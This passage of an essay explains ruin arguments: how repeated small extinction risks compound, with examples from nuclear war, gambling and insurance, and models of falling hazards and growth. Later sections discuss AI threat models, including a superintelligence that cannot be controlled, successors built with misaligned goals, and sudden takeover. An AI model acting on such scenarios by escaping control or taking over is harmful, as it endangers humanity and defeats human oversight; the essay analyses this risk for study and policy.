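# Ruin arguments: why repeated small extinction risks compound toward certainty, and whether AI releases must therefore carry none

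## What a ruin argument says and the arithmetic behind it

A ruin argument holds that a small chance of an irreversible loss, accepted again and again, becomes a near certainty of that loss. The usual illustration is Russian roulette. A player loads one chamber of a six-chambered revolver, spins the cylinder, puts the gun to his head and pulls the trigger. His chance of dying is one in six, about 17%, so he will probably live. If he spins and pulls ten times, the chance that he dies at some point is about 84%, even though the tenth pull is no more dangerous than the first.

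The same reasoning seems to apply to any dangerous activity that people mean to continue, such as keeping nuclear arsenals ready to fire or building ever more capable AI systems. People who use it often conclude that nobody should run any fixed risk of extinction, since nobody can run one forever.

Ruin here means a loss from which there is no recovery. The word comes from the mathematics of gambling and insurance, where it refers to a gambler losing all his money or an insurer becoming insolvent. In *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014) use the standard example of a gambler who loses his whole fortune and so cannot return to the game. A gambler who loses only half his money can go out and earn more. Their example from biology is the extinction of a species. They consider the risks people take with their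 own property mostly a private matter, and are concerned with policy makers who put everyone at risk. In arguments about technology, the ruin in question is usually human extinction.

Mathematicians call the point of no return an absorbing barrier, because a process that reaches it stops there. An exposure is one occasion on which ruin could happen, such as a pull of the trigger, a bet, or a year spent under some threat. The hazard is the probability of ruin at one exposure, given survival until then. The survival probability is the chance of getting through a whole series of exposures without ruin. In Russian roulette with a fresh spin before each pull, the hazard stays at one in six, but the player's survival probability, calculated before he starts, falls with each additional pull he plans to make.

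### The compounding formula

Suppose a thousand people play, each with his own gun. On average the first pull leaves about 833 of them alive, the second 694, the third 579 and the tenth 162. Each round removes a sixth of whoever is left, and the formula only puts this into symbols. Write p for the hazard and n for the number of exposures. The chance of surviving one exposure is 1 − p, the chance of surviving n of them is 1 − p multiplied by itself n times, and ruin takes up the remainder:

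chance of ruin after n exposures = 1 − (1 − p)^n

The survival probabilities can be multiplied because the hazard is by definition conditional on having survived so far. The formula assumes that p is constant. If p varies, the survival probability is the product (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ).

The chance of dying within six pulls, each with a one-in-six risk, is 66.5%. Adding the risks would give 100%, and a seventh pull would take the total past that. Addition overstates the risk because a player who died at the second pull can't die again at the sixth. Surviving earlier pulls doesn't make the next one more dangerous, so the tenth carries the same one-in-six risk for those who reach it as the first did. But as the series gets longer, the chance, judged from the start, of dying at some point in it rises toward certainty.

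For small hazards there is a handier form. When p is small, the natural logarithm of 1 − p is very close to −p, so (1 − p)^n is very close to e^(−pn), where e is the constant 2.718…, and

chance of ruin after n exposures ≈ 1 − e^(−pn)

The approximation is rough for roulette, giving 81% after ten pulls where the exact figure is 84%. At a hazard of one in ten thousand, the two versions agree to four decimal places even after 10,000 exposures. In the approximation, the chance of ruin depends only on the hazard multiplied by the number of exposures, so making an activity ten times safer and then doing it ten times as often leaves that chance unchanged.

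A player lasts 1/p exposures on average, counting the fatal one. He always makes the first pull, makes the second with probability 1 − p, the third with probability (1 − p)², and so on, and the sum 1 + (1 − p) + (1 − p)² + … equals 1/p. For roulette that is six pulls. A few very lucky players raise this average, so a better guide to the typical case is the half-life, the number of exposures after which the chance of ruin reaches 50%. Solving (1 − p)^n = 1/2 for n gives about 0.69/p when p is small. Roulette's hazard is too large for this approximation. Its exact half-life is 3.8 pulls, so more than half of the players are dead after four. When p is small, about 63% of players are ruined within the average waiting time of 1/p exposures, since 1 − e^(−1) is about 0.63.

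A betting system can have a long record of success and still carry a risk of ruin. Martin Hellman's chapter *Nuclear War* describes the doubling strategy, in which a gambler stakes a dollar on a coin toss, doubles the stake after every loss, and stops at his first win, which always leaves him one dollar ahead. With unlimited funds he cannot fail. With limited funds, as Hellman points out, a small chance of losing everything exactly offsets the large chance of winning a dollar. Suppose he brings $1,023, enough for ten bets in a row. He loses all ten with a probability of 1 in 1,024, so on 99.9% of evenings he goes home a dollar richer. If he pockets the dollar and returns every evening with the same $1,023, he wins every time until the evening he loses it all, and there is an even chance that this happens within about 710 evenings, a little under two years.

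### A hazard of one in ten thousand

Taleb and his co-authors gave the ruin argument its most commonly cited form. They write that someone who takes a tiny risk of ruin as a one-off, survives, and then takes another one-off "will eventually go bust with probability 1". Their example of a small risk is one in ten thousand, and they say the probability of ruin approaches 1 as such exposures accumulate.

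In the example, a single exposure carries a 0.01% chance of ruin, which most people would round down to zero. The formula gives a 1% chance of ruin after 100 exposures, 9.5% after 1,000, and about 63% after 10,000. The chance passes 50% at about 6,930 exposures and reaches 99% at about 46,050. For the first several hundred exposures, the total grows almost linearly, as if the risks simply added up, and the curve flattens only once ruin has become fairly likely.

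"With probability 1" is a statement about a limit. The probability of surviving an endless series of exposures is zero, but after any finite number some chance of survival remains. At a risk of one in ten thousand per exposure, that chance is about 0.005% after 100,000 exposures. "Ruin is certain" is therefore shorthand for saying that, for any level of confidence short of complete certainty, some finite number of exposures will bring the chance of ruin above it.

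In the 2014 paper, Taleb and colleagues argue that people get confused because a small risk looks reasonable when treated as a "one-off". But if it is reasonable, then so is another just like it, and the same reasoning can be repeated without limit. They conclude that a strategy of taking such risks is unsustainable, and that people must treat any genuine risk of total ruin as though it were inevitable.

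They say some classes of risk are not ruin problems because their probability is zero for practical purposes. Their evidence is that the earth has survived trillions of natural variations a day for three billion years. The argument applies to risks that are small but real, and it leaves open how to tell a real one-in-ten-thousand risk from one that is practically zero.

### Certain, but by when?

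The probability of ruin approaches one under any fixed hazard above zero, so the theorem doesn't show how soon ruin becomes likely. That time can differ by factors of thousands or millions, depending on the size of the hazard.

| Hazard per exposure | Chance of ruin after 100 exposures | Exposures for a 50% chance | Exposures for a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 6 | over 99.9999% | 4 | 26 |
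| 1 in 100 | 63% | 69 | 459 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% | about 6,930 | about 46,050 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.01% | about 693,000 | about 4.6 million |

Converting exposures into time requires knowing how often they occur. If each exposure carries a one in ten thousand risk, the half-life is 19 years with daily exposures and almost seven thousand years with yearly ones. An annual hazard of 6.7% makes ruin more likely than not within a decade. At seven in ten million, that takes about a million years. Ruin is eventually certain in both cases, but a government would rightly treat them as wholly different problems.

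A claim of eventual ruin is therefore compatible with almost any level of danger unless the speaker specifies a horizon, meaning the length of time or number of exposures over which they expect the risk to continue.

### Earlier use: nuclear war

Writers on nuclear weapons were reasoning this way decades before 2014. According to The Strategist's *Is nuclear war inevitable?* (2022), the novelist C. P. Snow, who had trained as a scientist, declared in 1960 that a nuclear war was "a mathematical certainty" within ten years. The political scientist John Mueller, in *Nuclear Weapons Don’t Matter* (2018), instead reports that Snow called it a "certainty" that several nuclear weapons would go off within ten years. The two predictions differ because a weapon can go off by accident without starting a war.

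In the first version, the annual hazard has to be about 37% for a nuclear war to be 99% likely within ten years. That is more than twice the risk of one pull at Russian roulette. The ten years passed without a nuclear war, which is evidence against a hazard of 37% but doesn't rule out the weaker claim that a war will come some day. Campaigners kept using Snow's phrase. According to The Strategist, Helen Caldicott of the Nuclear Freeze movement warned in the 1980s that the build-up of weapons would make nuclear war a mathematical certainty.

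The fullest statement from that decade is Hellman's winter 1985 essay, *On the Inevitability and Prevention of Nuclear War*. Hellman, a Stanford electrical engineer best known for helping to invent public-key cryptography, drew a diagram with two states. In one, which he labelled armed defence, the world has its armies and its limited wars. The other is global war. Before nuclear weapons, the world could move in both directions. It entered global war in 1914 and left in 1918, then entered again in 1939 and left in 1945. Hellman argued that now there might be no way back. The evidence on effects such as nuclear winter was still open to dispute, but good engineering practice calls for worst-case assumptions where lives are at stake, so he treated global war as an absorbing state, meaning one the world could not leave.

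In Hellman's account, each small war is a pull of the trigger in Russian roulette, and so is each threat of force and each day on which a missile or a computer can fail. He wrote that global war must eventually happen as long as its chance stays above zero, and he too called this a mathematical certainty, without giving a date. He went too far in adding that it makes no difference if the probability varies over time, because a risk that shrinks quickly enough can leave a good chance of avoiding ruin forever.

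Hellman's later chapter came closer to giving a timetable. He observed that someone who plays Russian roulette with a 600-chambered revolver can expect to live a hundred times as long as someone who uses an ordinary one, but that the lower probability changes only the time scale. Someone who plays once a day with the 600-chambered revolver has roughly a 5% chance of dying in the first month. Hellman wrote that the many small daily chances of nuclear war add up to a risk that is no longer small over a year, is significant over a decade, and makes war "virtually inevitable" over a century. He included false alarms among these chances, and the United States alone had 3,703 low-level ones in 1979 and the first half of 1980. He gave no figure for the total yearly risk, but if "virtually inevitable" means 99%, it would have to be about 4.5%.

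Hellman used very different figures elsewhere. In *Rethinking National Security*, a note on the risks that outlasted the Cold War, he supposed an annual risk of world war of only 1 in 500, which he offered as a possibly optimistic case and not as his estimate. He pointed out that over the eighty-year life of a child born today, this comes close to the risk of pulling the trigger once in Russian roulette (15% compared with 17%). Over a century the risk would be 18%, which is alarming but far from inevitable. Hellman (2022), in *Sixty Years After the Cuban Missile Crisis*, judged that the world had been pulling the trigger once every fifteen years before the war in Ukraine and was pulling it once a year while that war lasted. With a six-chamber gun, the first rate gives a half-life of about 57 years and the second gives one of less than four. At 1 in 500 a year, the half-life is about 346 years.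 The longest and shortest of these half-lives differ nearly a hundredfold entirely because Hellman assumed different levels of risk, since the formula is the same.

Scholars still use the argument. In *Nuclear war as a predictable surprise*, the political scientist Matthew Rendall (2022) holds that any event with a non-zero probability over a finite period is all but inevitable, given long enough. He thinks this applies to nuclear war even though it depends on human choices. Murder depends on human choices too, yet in a city with ten murders a year, one can be confident that somebody will be murdered in the next decade unless something changes drastically. Similarly, most planes land safely because of skill, but some still crash.

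Rendall is more open than most about the time horizon. He grants that if the annual probability is low enough, humanity might solve the problem or be destroyed by something else before a nuclear war happens. He replies that the annual risk of nuclear war is probably closer to one in a hundred than to one in a million. A risk of one in a hundred gives a half-life of 69 years, within the lifetime of people now alive, while one in a million gives 693,000 years, more than twice as long as our species has existed. His practical case therefore depends on his estimate of the annual risk, which does not follow from the theorem.

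People handle the time horizon loosely. For example, an article in The Strategist setting out the case for abolishing nuclear weapons says that a 1% chance of nuclear war every forty years becomes 99% after 8,000 years. The chance after 200 such periods is about 87%, and reaching 99% takes some 18,000 years. The error hardly matters to the dispute, because few people's policy views depend on whether a war is 87% or 99% likely by the year 10,000, and humans may have more pressing concerns by then, as the article itself remarks.

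### The argument for zero risk

Up to this point the arithmetic yields a forecast. The argument that turns the forecast into a demand for zero risk has five steps:

1. The exposures continue without end.
2. The hazard at each exposure never falls below some fixed positive level.
3. So ruin, sooner or later, is nearly certain.
4. Near-certain ruin is unacceptable.
5. So no exposure may carry any risk of ruin.

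Steps 1 and 2 are claims about the world that must be established separately for each activity. Step 3 follows from them by the formula. If h is the fixed level, every factor in the survival probability is at most 1 − h, so the chance of surviving n exposures is at most (1 − h)^n, which shrinks toward zero as n grows. The hazard can vary from one exposure to the next, provided it never drops below h. Step 4 is a value judgement, and few people will dispute it where ruin means human extinction.

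Step 5 is a rule about single exposures, while the steps before it concern the whole series. Taleb and colleagues connect the two by applying the one-off reasoning to each exposure in turn. Suppose an official allows one exposure because its risk is tiny. The next exposure carries just as tiny a risk, so the same reason allows it too, and so on. A reason that permits each exposure permits all of them, and together they bring near-certain ruin. On this view, the official's reason was bad from the start and should be rejected at the first exposure. Where ruin is at stake, they say, the only strategy that matters is to ensure that nobody takes an action that can lead to it, or to change the available actions until ruin is no longer possible. They also base the rule on the claim that the harm from ruin is in effect infinite, and they confine it to fat-tailed risks of harm that can spread through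 a whole system.

Hellman drew a different conclusion from the same forecast. He said that the way to survive roulette is to stop playing, and he added a third state, a world beyond war, to his two-state diagram. This state is also absorbing, so a world that reached it would not slide back. Hellman wanted to end the series of pulls, which would make step 1 false. He had little interest in a safety standard for each pull, and in the later chapter he wrote that even halving the number of warheads, from 50,000 to 25,000, would leave the outcome just as inevitable.

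In the AI version of the argument, each release of a frontier model is one exposure. A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest capability of its time, and a release is when its developer makes it available for others to use. Step 1 becomes the claim that developers will keep releasing such models without end, and step 2 becomes the claim that every release brings at least some fixed chance of human extinction. The conclusion is a zero per-release standard, under which a developer may release a new model only if doing so adds no chance of human extinction.

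## Cases where repeated risk does not lead to certain ruin

The argument for zero risk assumes that the hazard never drops below some fixed positive level, but many dangerous activities get safer with practice. Commercial flying, for instance, kills far fewer passengers per flight than it did in the 1950s. If the hazard keeps falling fast enough, people can go on taking risks forever, with some danger every time, and still have a good chance of avoiding ruin.

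### How fast the hazard has to fall

If the hazards at successive exposures are p₁, p₂, p₃, …, each below 1, then the chance of surviving every exposure is the infinite product (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)(1 − p₃)… This product is above zero exactly when the sum p₁ + p₂ + p₃ + … is finite.

Suppose first that the sum of the hazards is infinite. For any hazard p, 1 − p is at most e^(−p), so the chance of surviving n exposures is at most e^(−(p₁ + … + pₙ)). As n increases, the sum in the exponent grows without limit, so the bound shrinks to zero and ruin is certain.

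Now suppose that the sum is finite. Then after some exposure, say the Nth, the remaining hazards add up to less than one half. The chance of ruin is never greater than the sum of the hazards, as with the six pulls at roulette, so anyone who survives the first N exposures has a better than even chance of surviving forever. The chance of surviving those first N is also positive, because it is a product of finitely many positive numbers. The long-run survival probability is the product of these two chances, so it is above zero.

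*Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) applies the same condition to a hazard that varies continuously over time. It defines cumulative risk, X, as the area under the curve of hazard against time. The probability of surviving forever is e^(−X), which is above zero only if X is finite.

A falling hazard isn't enough by itself. Let the hazard at the kth exposure be 1/(k+1), so that the hazards run 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on. The chances of surviving each exposure are then 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and so on, and in their product each numerator cancels the denominator before it:

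(1/2)(2/3)(3/4)…(n/(n+1)) = 1/(n+1)

After 99 exposures the chance of survival is 1%, and after 999 it is 0.1%. Ruin is eventually certain even though the risk from each exposure falls toward zero.

If the hazards are squared, to 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, ruin is no longer certain. Because 1 − 1/(k+1)² equals k(k+2)/(k+1)², a similar cancellation leaves a survival probability of (n+2)/(2(n+1)) after n exposures. That is 75% after the first exposure and about 54.5% after the tenth. It approaches 50% but never drops below it, so the chance of surviving forever is 50%, even though every exposure carries some risk.

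In a much safer series, the first exposure carries a 0.5% risk of ruin, the second 0.25%, the third 0.125%, and so on, halving each time. These risks add up to 1%, and the chance of ruin over the whole endless series is slightly less, about 0.997%. People can use the same halving to plan a risk budget, which is a ceiling on the total probability of ruin. They choose the ceiling first and then allocate half of what is left to each new exposure.

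| Hazard at the kth exposure | Survive 10 | Survive 100 | Survive forever |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1%, constant | 90.4% | 36.6% | 0 |
| 1/(k+1) | 9.1% | 1.0% | 0 |
| 1/(k+1)² | 54.5% | 50.5% | 50% |
| 1%/k | 97.1% | 94.9% | 0 |
| 1%/2^k | 99.0% | 99.0% | 99.0% |

The last column can mislead if read alone, as the hazard of 1%/k shows. Ruin is certain in this case because the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit. But it grows so slowly that the chance of ruin reaches 50% only after nearly 10^30 exposures, far more than the number of seconds since the universe began (about 4 × 10^17). Anyone who had to choose would take this series over the one with hazards of 1/(k+1)², even though only the latter offers any chance of surviving forever. Like the theorem about constant hazards, the finite-sum condition concerns an infinite future, so it can rank two options in the wrong order over any horizon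 that people plan for.

### Gamblers and insurers with growing reserves

Repeated risk does not always make ruin certain in classical ruin theory either, the branch of mathematics that the term comes from. A gambler who starts with 100 units and stakes one unit on each bet, with a 51% chance of winning each time, has about a 1.8% chance of ever going broke, even if he never stops playing.

To see why, let r be the probability that he ever falls one unit below his current position. He loses the next bet with probability 0.49, which puts him one unit down immediately. If he wins instead, with probability 0.51, he then has to fall two units, which has probability r². So r = 0.49 + 0.51r². This equation has two solutions, r = 1 and r = 0.49/0.51, which is about 0.961. If r were 1, he would be certain to keep falling forever, one unit after another, which can't happen to someone who gains two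 units per hundred bets on average. So r is 0.961. To go broke, he must fall one unit a hundred times, which has probability (0.49/0.51)^100, or 1.8%.

His chance of ruin falls from 67% with a starting reserve of 10 units to about 0.03% with 200. If the coin is fair, so he has no edge, the two solutions of the equation coincide at r = 1, and he eventually goes broke however much he starts with, provided the other side has unlimited money.

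In the favourable game, the hazards have a finite sum. The gambler can't go broke in the first 99 bets, and if he survives for long, it is usually because his reserve has grown so large that only an extraordinary run of losses could exhaust it. Hellman's doubling gambler, however, faces the same hazard every evening because he never adds his winnings to his reserve.

A reserve also stops protecting a gambler who raises his stakes along with it. Suppose he sets his stake at a hundredth of his fortune after every win and never lowers it after a loss. A hundred straight losses after a win then wipe him out, no matter how rich he has become. The probability of such a run is about one in 10^31, but it does not shrink as he grows richer, so ruin is certain again even though every bet is in his favour.

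The Swedish mathematicians Filip Lundberg and Harald Cramér worked out the corresponding theory for insurers in the early twentieth century. In their model, an insurer starts with a reserve u, collects premiums at a steady rate, and pays claims of random size at random times. If premiums only match the average claims, the insurer will eventually become insolvent. If premiums exceed the average claims, and very large claims are rare enough, the chance of ever becoming insolvent is at most e^(−Ru), where R is a positive number that depends on the profit margin and the spread of claim sizes. The gambler's formula has the same form, with R equal to the logarithm of 0.51/0.49, about 0.04. An insurer with exponentially distributed claims, a 10% margin and a reserve of fifty average claims has about a 1% chance of ever becoming insolvent.

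It is hard to find a similar reserve against a single event that kills everyone. The gambler survives each lost bet and can win the money back. A Russian roulette player who earns a fortune between pulls is no safer at the next one, because the money doesn't protect him from the bullet. Likewise, a year without nuclear war does not by itself build up a reserve against the next crisis. Shelters, vaccine stockpiles or self-sufficient settlements on other planets might absorb some catastrophes, but somebody has to build them. Anyone who expects humanity to last therefore needs some other reason to think that the hazard falls fast enough.

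### State risk and transition risk

Repeated risk does not always lead to certain ruin, in part because some dangers come from a temporary condition. The EA Forum article *State vs. step risk* traces the distinction between state risks and transition risks to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. A state risk accumulates for as long as a condition lasts. For example, a large asteroid is more likely to hit the earth by 2030 than by 2029, unless somebody learns to deflect asteroids. A transition risk arises in moving from one condition to another, and making the move take twice as long does not generally double the risk. The article names AI as perhaps the clearest example of a transition risk.

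Keeping nuclear weapons ready to fire is a state risk, and Hellman's wish for a world beyond war was a proposal to end that state. The compounding formula fits such risks well, as long as the state lasts and nobody makes it safer. A transition that people make once adds only one term to the sum of hazards, so compounding is no reason to object to it. A 10% chance of extinction in one transition would still be appalling simply because it is so large. The ruin argument applies again only when a society makes one risky transition after another.

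*The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Bostrom, 2019) compares such a series to drawing balls from an urn. Each ball is an invention, and people draw it without knowing its colour. Most balls so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been grey. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nobody can put a ball back, because, as Bostrom writes, "We can invent but we cannot un-invent".

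As his main illustration, Bostrom imagines that anyone could have set off a nuclear explosion with a battery, a piece of metal and some glass. Governments could hardly have suppressed the knowledge or confiscated all the glass. In fact, a bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to make, and he attributes this to luck.

Ruin is certain for people who keep drawing from an urn that holds a fixed number of balls, at least one of them black. It need not be certain if the urn never empties, because the chance of drawing black may shrink from one draw to the next. A commenter in the forum discussion *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis (Nick Bostrom’s new paper)* proposed a further change to the metaphor, in which each ball drawn affects the colours of those still inside. For example, a cheap, fast way of making vaccines might turn some black balls grey.

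Bostrom denies that his hypothesis means civilisation is doomed. The hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make devastation extremely likely unless the world leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states have limited power to prevent crimes, no institution reliably solves global problems, and people's motives vary so widely that a few would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them. Much stronger policing and global governance could remove the danger, though they would obviously restrict liberty. Bostrom adds that vulnerabilities can disappear, for instance when a defence becomes affordable. His definition of devastation also includes events well short of the ruin that a ruin argument requires, such as the death of 15% of the world's population or a fall of more than half in world output lasting over a decade.

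In *The Precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord calls the condition in which the sum of hazards stops growing dangerously existential security. He describes it as "a place where existential risk is low and stays low", where existential risk means the risk of extinction or of some other permanent destruction of humanity's potential. According to the forum post *What is existential security*, the yearly risk need not be zero, but it must either trend downward indefinitely or be extremely low and roughly stable.

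Neither alternative guarantees a chance of surviving forever. A risk that falls like 1/(k+1) still ends in ruin, and so does any stable risk. But humanity can last a very long time if the risk is low enough. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite an estimate that natural causes such as asteroids and supervolcanoes have less than a one in 870,000 chance of causing human extinction each year. At exactly that level, humanity would have a 50% chance of surviving at least 600,000 years or so. Their model leaves out natural risk, so "surviving forever" in it means lasting until a natural catastrophe strikes. That seems the sensible reading for policy, since decisions about weapons or technology won't depend on whether humanity outlives the sun.

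### The time of perils

Many people who think existential risk is high now expect it to fall later. The astronomer Carl Sagan imagined civilisations across the galaxy discovering powers that could destroy them. Some limit those powers and pass safely through a "time of perils", while others perish. If humanity is in such a period, it faces a limited number of dangerous exposures, and the ruin argument is much weaker once the period is over.

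The philosopher David Thorstad examines this hypothesis in *High risk, low reward*, which disputes the claim that reducing existential risk is astronomically more valuable than causes such as reducing poverty. In his models, humanity can expect only four more centuries if the risk of extinction stays at 20% per century, and nearly a thousand centuries if it stays at 0.1%. So a person who thinks the risk is high and hopes for a long future has to believe that the risk will fall a long way.

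The risk also has to fall soon. With a 20% risk in each perilous century, the chance of reaching safety is 64% if the period lasts two centuries, 11% if it lasts ten, and about 1 in 70,000 if it lasts fifty. Thorstad compares someone who faces a 20% daily chance of dying for one weekend with someone who faces it for a year. It makes sense for the first person to spend heavily on getting through the weekend. The second is almost certain to die whatever he does, and may as well enjoy himself. In Thorstad's model, if the risk after the perilous period is 0.1% per century, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth 16 centuries of human life at today's value when the period lasts two centuries, and a tenth of one century when it lasts fifty.

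Thorstad doubts that the risk will fall so far so soon. People fear extinction because new technology is so destructive, and future technology will be more powerful still, so the same reasoning suggests that the risk will rise unless something intervenes. Sagan and Ord hope that growing wisdom will reduce it. Thorstad thinks this proposal lacks detail, and he examines one form of wisdom, greater international unity. If a country with 5% of the world's population became part of a single world actor, its government would act for twenty times as many people, so reducing the risk would become at most twenty times as important to it. For China and India, which each have over 15%, the factor would be less than seven. Thorstad thinks the required fall in risk is orders of magnitude larger.

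Ord is equally unpersuaded by settlement in space. Colonies would protect humanity against asteroids, but he puts the existential risk from all natural causes over the next century at one in ten thousand, against one in six for existential risk as a whole. Most of the total risk comes from human activity. A hostile superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than any human, would be unlikely to spare a few colonists on Mars.

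These objections show that people who expect a time of perils need to explain how it would end, but not that it won't end. In a footnote to his paper, Thorstad sets aside one of the most popular explanations, that advanced AI will end the period, for example by putting civilisation under a single authority able to manage the risks. In a comment on Riley Harris's summary of the paper, one reader complained that it leaves out the main reason most people believe the hypothesis. Another defended the omission, arguing that nobody has shown such an AI to be likely. Both have a point, since the AI explanation is the one that most needs testing, and it relies on the technology that many pessimists consider the greatest danger.

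### Can faster progress lower the total risk?

Trammell and Aschenbrenner's economic model is a more definite account of how the hazard might fall. It also implies that speeding up technology can make extinction less likely, which many people find perverse.

In the simplest version, the hazard depends only on the level of technology, which keeps advancing. If one stage of development carries a risk of 0.1% a year and lasts fifty years, it adds 0.05 to cumulative risk. If society passes through it in twenty-five years, it adds 0.025. Moving faster lowers the total, even when the next stage is more dangerous than the present one, provided later stages are safe enough for the total to be finite. If the total is infinite, ruin is certain at either speed.

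Stopping is the worst choice in this version, because the hazard then stays at its present level forever. Trammell and Aschenbrenner ask what would happen if a shock returned the world to its 1924 state. The yearly hazard might be much lower than today's, but people would live through the past century's nuclear standoffs again, and with enough repetitions one of them would presumably end in catastrophe.

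None of this gives a reason to think later stages are safe. The paper provides one by adding a planner who can give up some consumption to reduce the risk. New technology always raises the hazard if policy stays the same, but it also makes society richer. As people grow richer, an extra unit of consumption does them less good, and they have more to lose from extinction. The planner therefore spends little on safety at first and a great deal later. The hazard rises and then falls, a pattern economists call a Kuznets curve after a similar hypothesis about inequality and growth.

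Whether the hazard falls fast enough to avoid certain ruin depends mainly on γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. When γ is exactly 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of welfare. The hazard falls in proportion to 1/t, where t is time, and ruin is certain, as it is with hazards of 1/(k+1). If γ is below 1, the hazard levels off at a positive value, so ruin is again certain. If γ is above 1, the hazard eventually falls exponentially, so cumulative risk is finite and humanity has a chance of surviving indefinitely.

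Trammell and Aschenbrenner take 1.5 as a central estimate from macroeconomics. They simulate a world that starts in 1949, where the hazard is about 0.1% a year today and peaks around the middle of this century. Its chance of surviving from now on is about 65%, and a sudden ten-year leap in technology raises that by about 0.7 percentage points. They chose the present hazard to match a figure from the economist Nicholas Stern, and other values partly to make the curve easy to see, so these results illustrate the mechanism and are not forecasts.

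Thorstad considers an earlier version, by Aschenbrenner alone, one of the best arguments for a time of perils, but he has two main doubts. The first is that consumption drives the risk in that version, whereas the dangers that most worry pessimists come from technology. The 2024 model avoids this objection because its hazard rises directly with technology. The second doubt is harder to answer. The planner in the model chooses the best policy, but safety is a global public good, each country would like the others to pay for it, and governments plan for the next election. Aschenbrenner had himself conceded that an eventual catastrophe may be impossible to avert if growth adds risk quickly and safety research yields less and less.

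Faster technological progress can also make ruin certain if safety doesn't keep up. In an example from Trammell and Aschenbrenner, safety measures improve over time independently of technology, dividing the hazard at time t by (1+t)², while technology multiplies it by (1+t)^k. If k is 1/2, cumulative risk is 2 and the chance of survival is e^(−2), about 14%. If faster progress raises k to 3/2, cumulative risk becomes infinite and the chance of survival is zero. They stress that they are not arguing against regulation. When faster growth lowers risk in their model, it does so largely because it brings severe regulation sooner.

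All this concerns state risk. If the danger instead comes from each new experiment, and an experiment is equally dangerous whenever it takes place, then doing the experiments sooner doesn't change the total risk, and stopping altogether is safest. A commenter in the forum discussion *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* objected to the early model on these grounds, suggesting that if growth stopped for a thousand years, the hazard would drop near zero because nobody would be inventing anything dangerous. That is plausible for engineered viruses that nobody has designed yet, but much less plausible for nuclear weapons, which already exist.

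The real world has both kinds of risk. In the December 2025 version of their paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner conclude that the growth rate with the lowest total risk is typically positive and may well be high. That version, as quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), adds that if doubling the rate of experiments more than doubles the danger, there is a limit to how fast it is safe to go, but some growth is still better than none as long as there is any state risk.

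AI is the obvious case where the result might fail. One participant in the forum thread *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to X-risk and growth* suspected that it breaks down if the coming peak in risk is high enough, and pointed out that society can spend more on safety without changing its rate of growth. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) finds that faster growth raises the extinction hazard in a world run by transformative AI that does nothing to reduce existential risk. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (McAleese, 2022) argues that delaying superintelligence gives people more time to make it safe, but that risks from other technologies, such as synthetic biology, keep accumulating. Delay therefore tends to lower the total risk if the danger from AI is large relative to the other dangers combined, and to raise it if the danger from AI is relatively small. People who agree on all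 the mathematics can still disagree about whether to slow AI down if they estimate these risks differently.

### Is the risk from AI run once or many times?

The AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy thinks the danger from superintelligence would never pass. On the Lex Fridman Podcast (*Transcript for Roman Yampolskiy*), he compared controlling such a system to building a "perpetual safety machine", which he considers as impossible as a perpetual motion machine. He said developers might keep the next few models safe, but the systems would keep learning, eventually modify themselves, and face a changing world and people who want to misuse them. Developers would have to write the most complex software ever made without bugs on the first attempt, and keep it free of bugs for a hundred years or more. Defenders can keep up for a while, he said, but not indefinitely, because they have to protect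 everything and an attacker needs only one weakness. He concluded that the only way to win is not to build such a system.

In terms of the ruin argument, Yampolskiy holds that exposures continue for as long as the system runs and that the hazard never falls far enough to avoid certain ruin. His demand for zero bugs is stronger than his case requires, because most bugs kill nobody. His interviewer, Lex Fridman, similarly objected that software doing something unintended is very different from software destroying civilisation. Yampolskiy replied that the damage a system can do grows with its abilities, so a failure that is harmless today would do harm in a system able to affect all of humanity.

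Even granting that reply, surviving a century does not require zero risk. If each day counts as one exposure, a 90% chance of lasting a hundred years requires an average risk of no more than about one in 350,000 a day. That is a severe standard, and Yampolskiy may be right that nobody can meet it, but he would have to show this separately, because it doesn't follow from the impossibility of zero risk over an infinite time.

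In an online forum debate on the same issue, one of two commenters argued that people run the risk only once. On this view, an AI with great influence might kill everyone, but if it doesn't, they will probably live long and healthy lives, because a system with goals has a reason to keep them from changing and does not acquire new ones at random.

The other commenter saw two ways the risk could recur. An AI may upgrade itself or design a more advanced successor, and it could then make mistakes on the same problem its human makers faced. Or it may behave well in almost every situation until an unfamiliar problem permanently changes its behavior for the worse. The commenter added that a system that chooses its actions partly by chance may always have a tiny probability of choosing a disastrous one. And even if the outcome depends entirely on whether the makers got the AI right at the start,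 a failure might not show for a long time.

Goal stability is only part of the answer. A system may want its successor to share its goals and still fail to build one that does, as its makers may have failed before it. The total risk then depends on how the hazard changes from one system to the next. Suppose the first system carries a 5% chance of extinction. If each system checks its successor well enough to halve the hazard, the total chance of extinction stays below 10% however many successors follow. If the hazard stays at 5%, the total passes 50% with the fourteenth system. If more capable systems are harder to check, the hazard could rise with each one.

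Damage short of extinction may also be permanent. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) contrasts a decisive catastrophe, such as a takeover by an uncontrollable superintelligence, with an accumulative one, in which many smaller disruptions weaken economic and political structures until they pass a critical threshold. In the accumulative case, society's resilience is something like the gambler's reserve. Each disruption uses some of it up and repairs can restore it, so society's chances depend on whether it recovers faster than it suffers new losses. A sudden takeover would leave no time for repairs, and there is no record of past handovers between such systems from which to estimate how likely a takeover is.

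## Unknown risks and what past survival shows

A Russian roulette player who loads the gun knows that the hazard is one in six, but nobody knows the yearly hazard of nuclear war, and Hellman's own estimates of it varied nearly a hundredfold. A forecaster therefore has to average over the possible values. Averaging makes the forecast probability of ruin rise more slowly over time, and it makes a safe record some evidence that the hazard is low, though often much weaker evidence than people think.

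### When nobody knows the hazard

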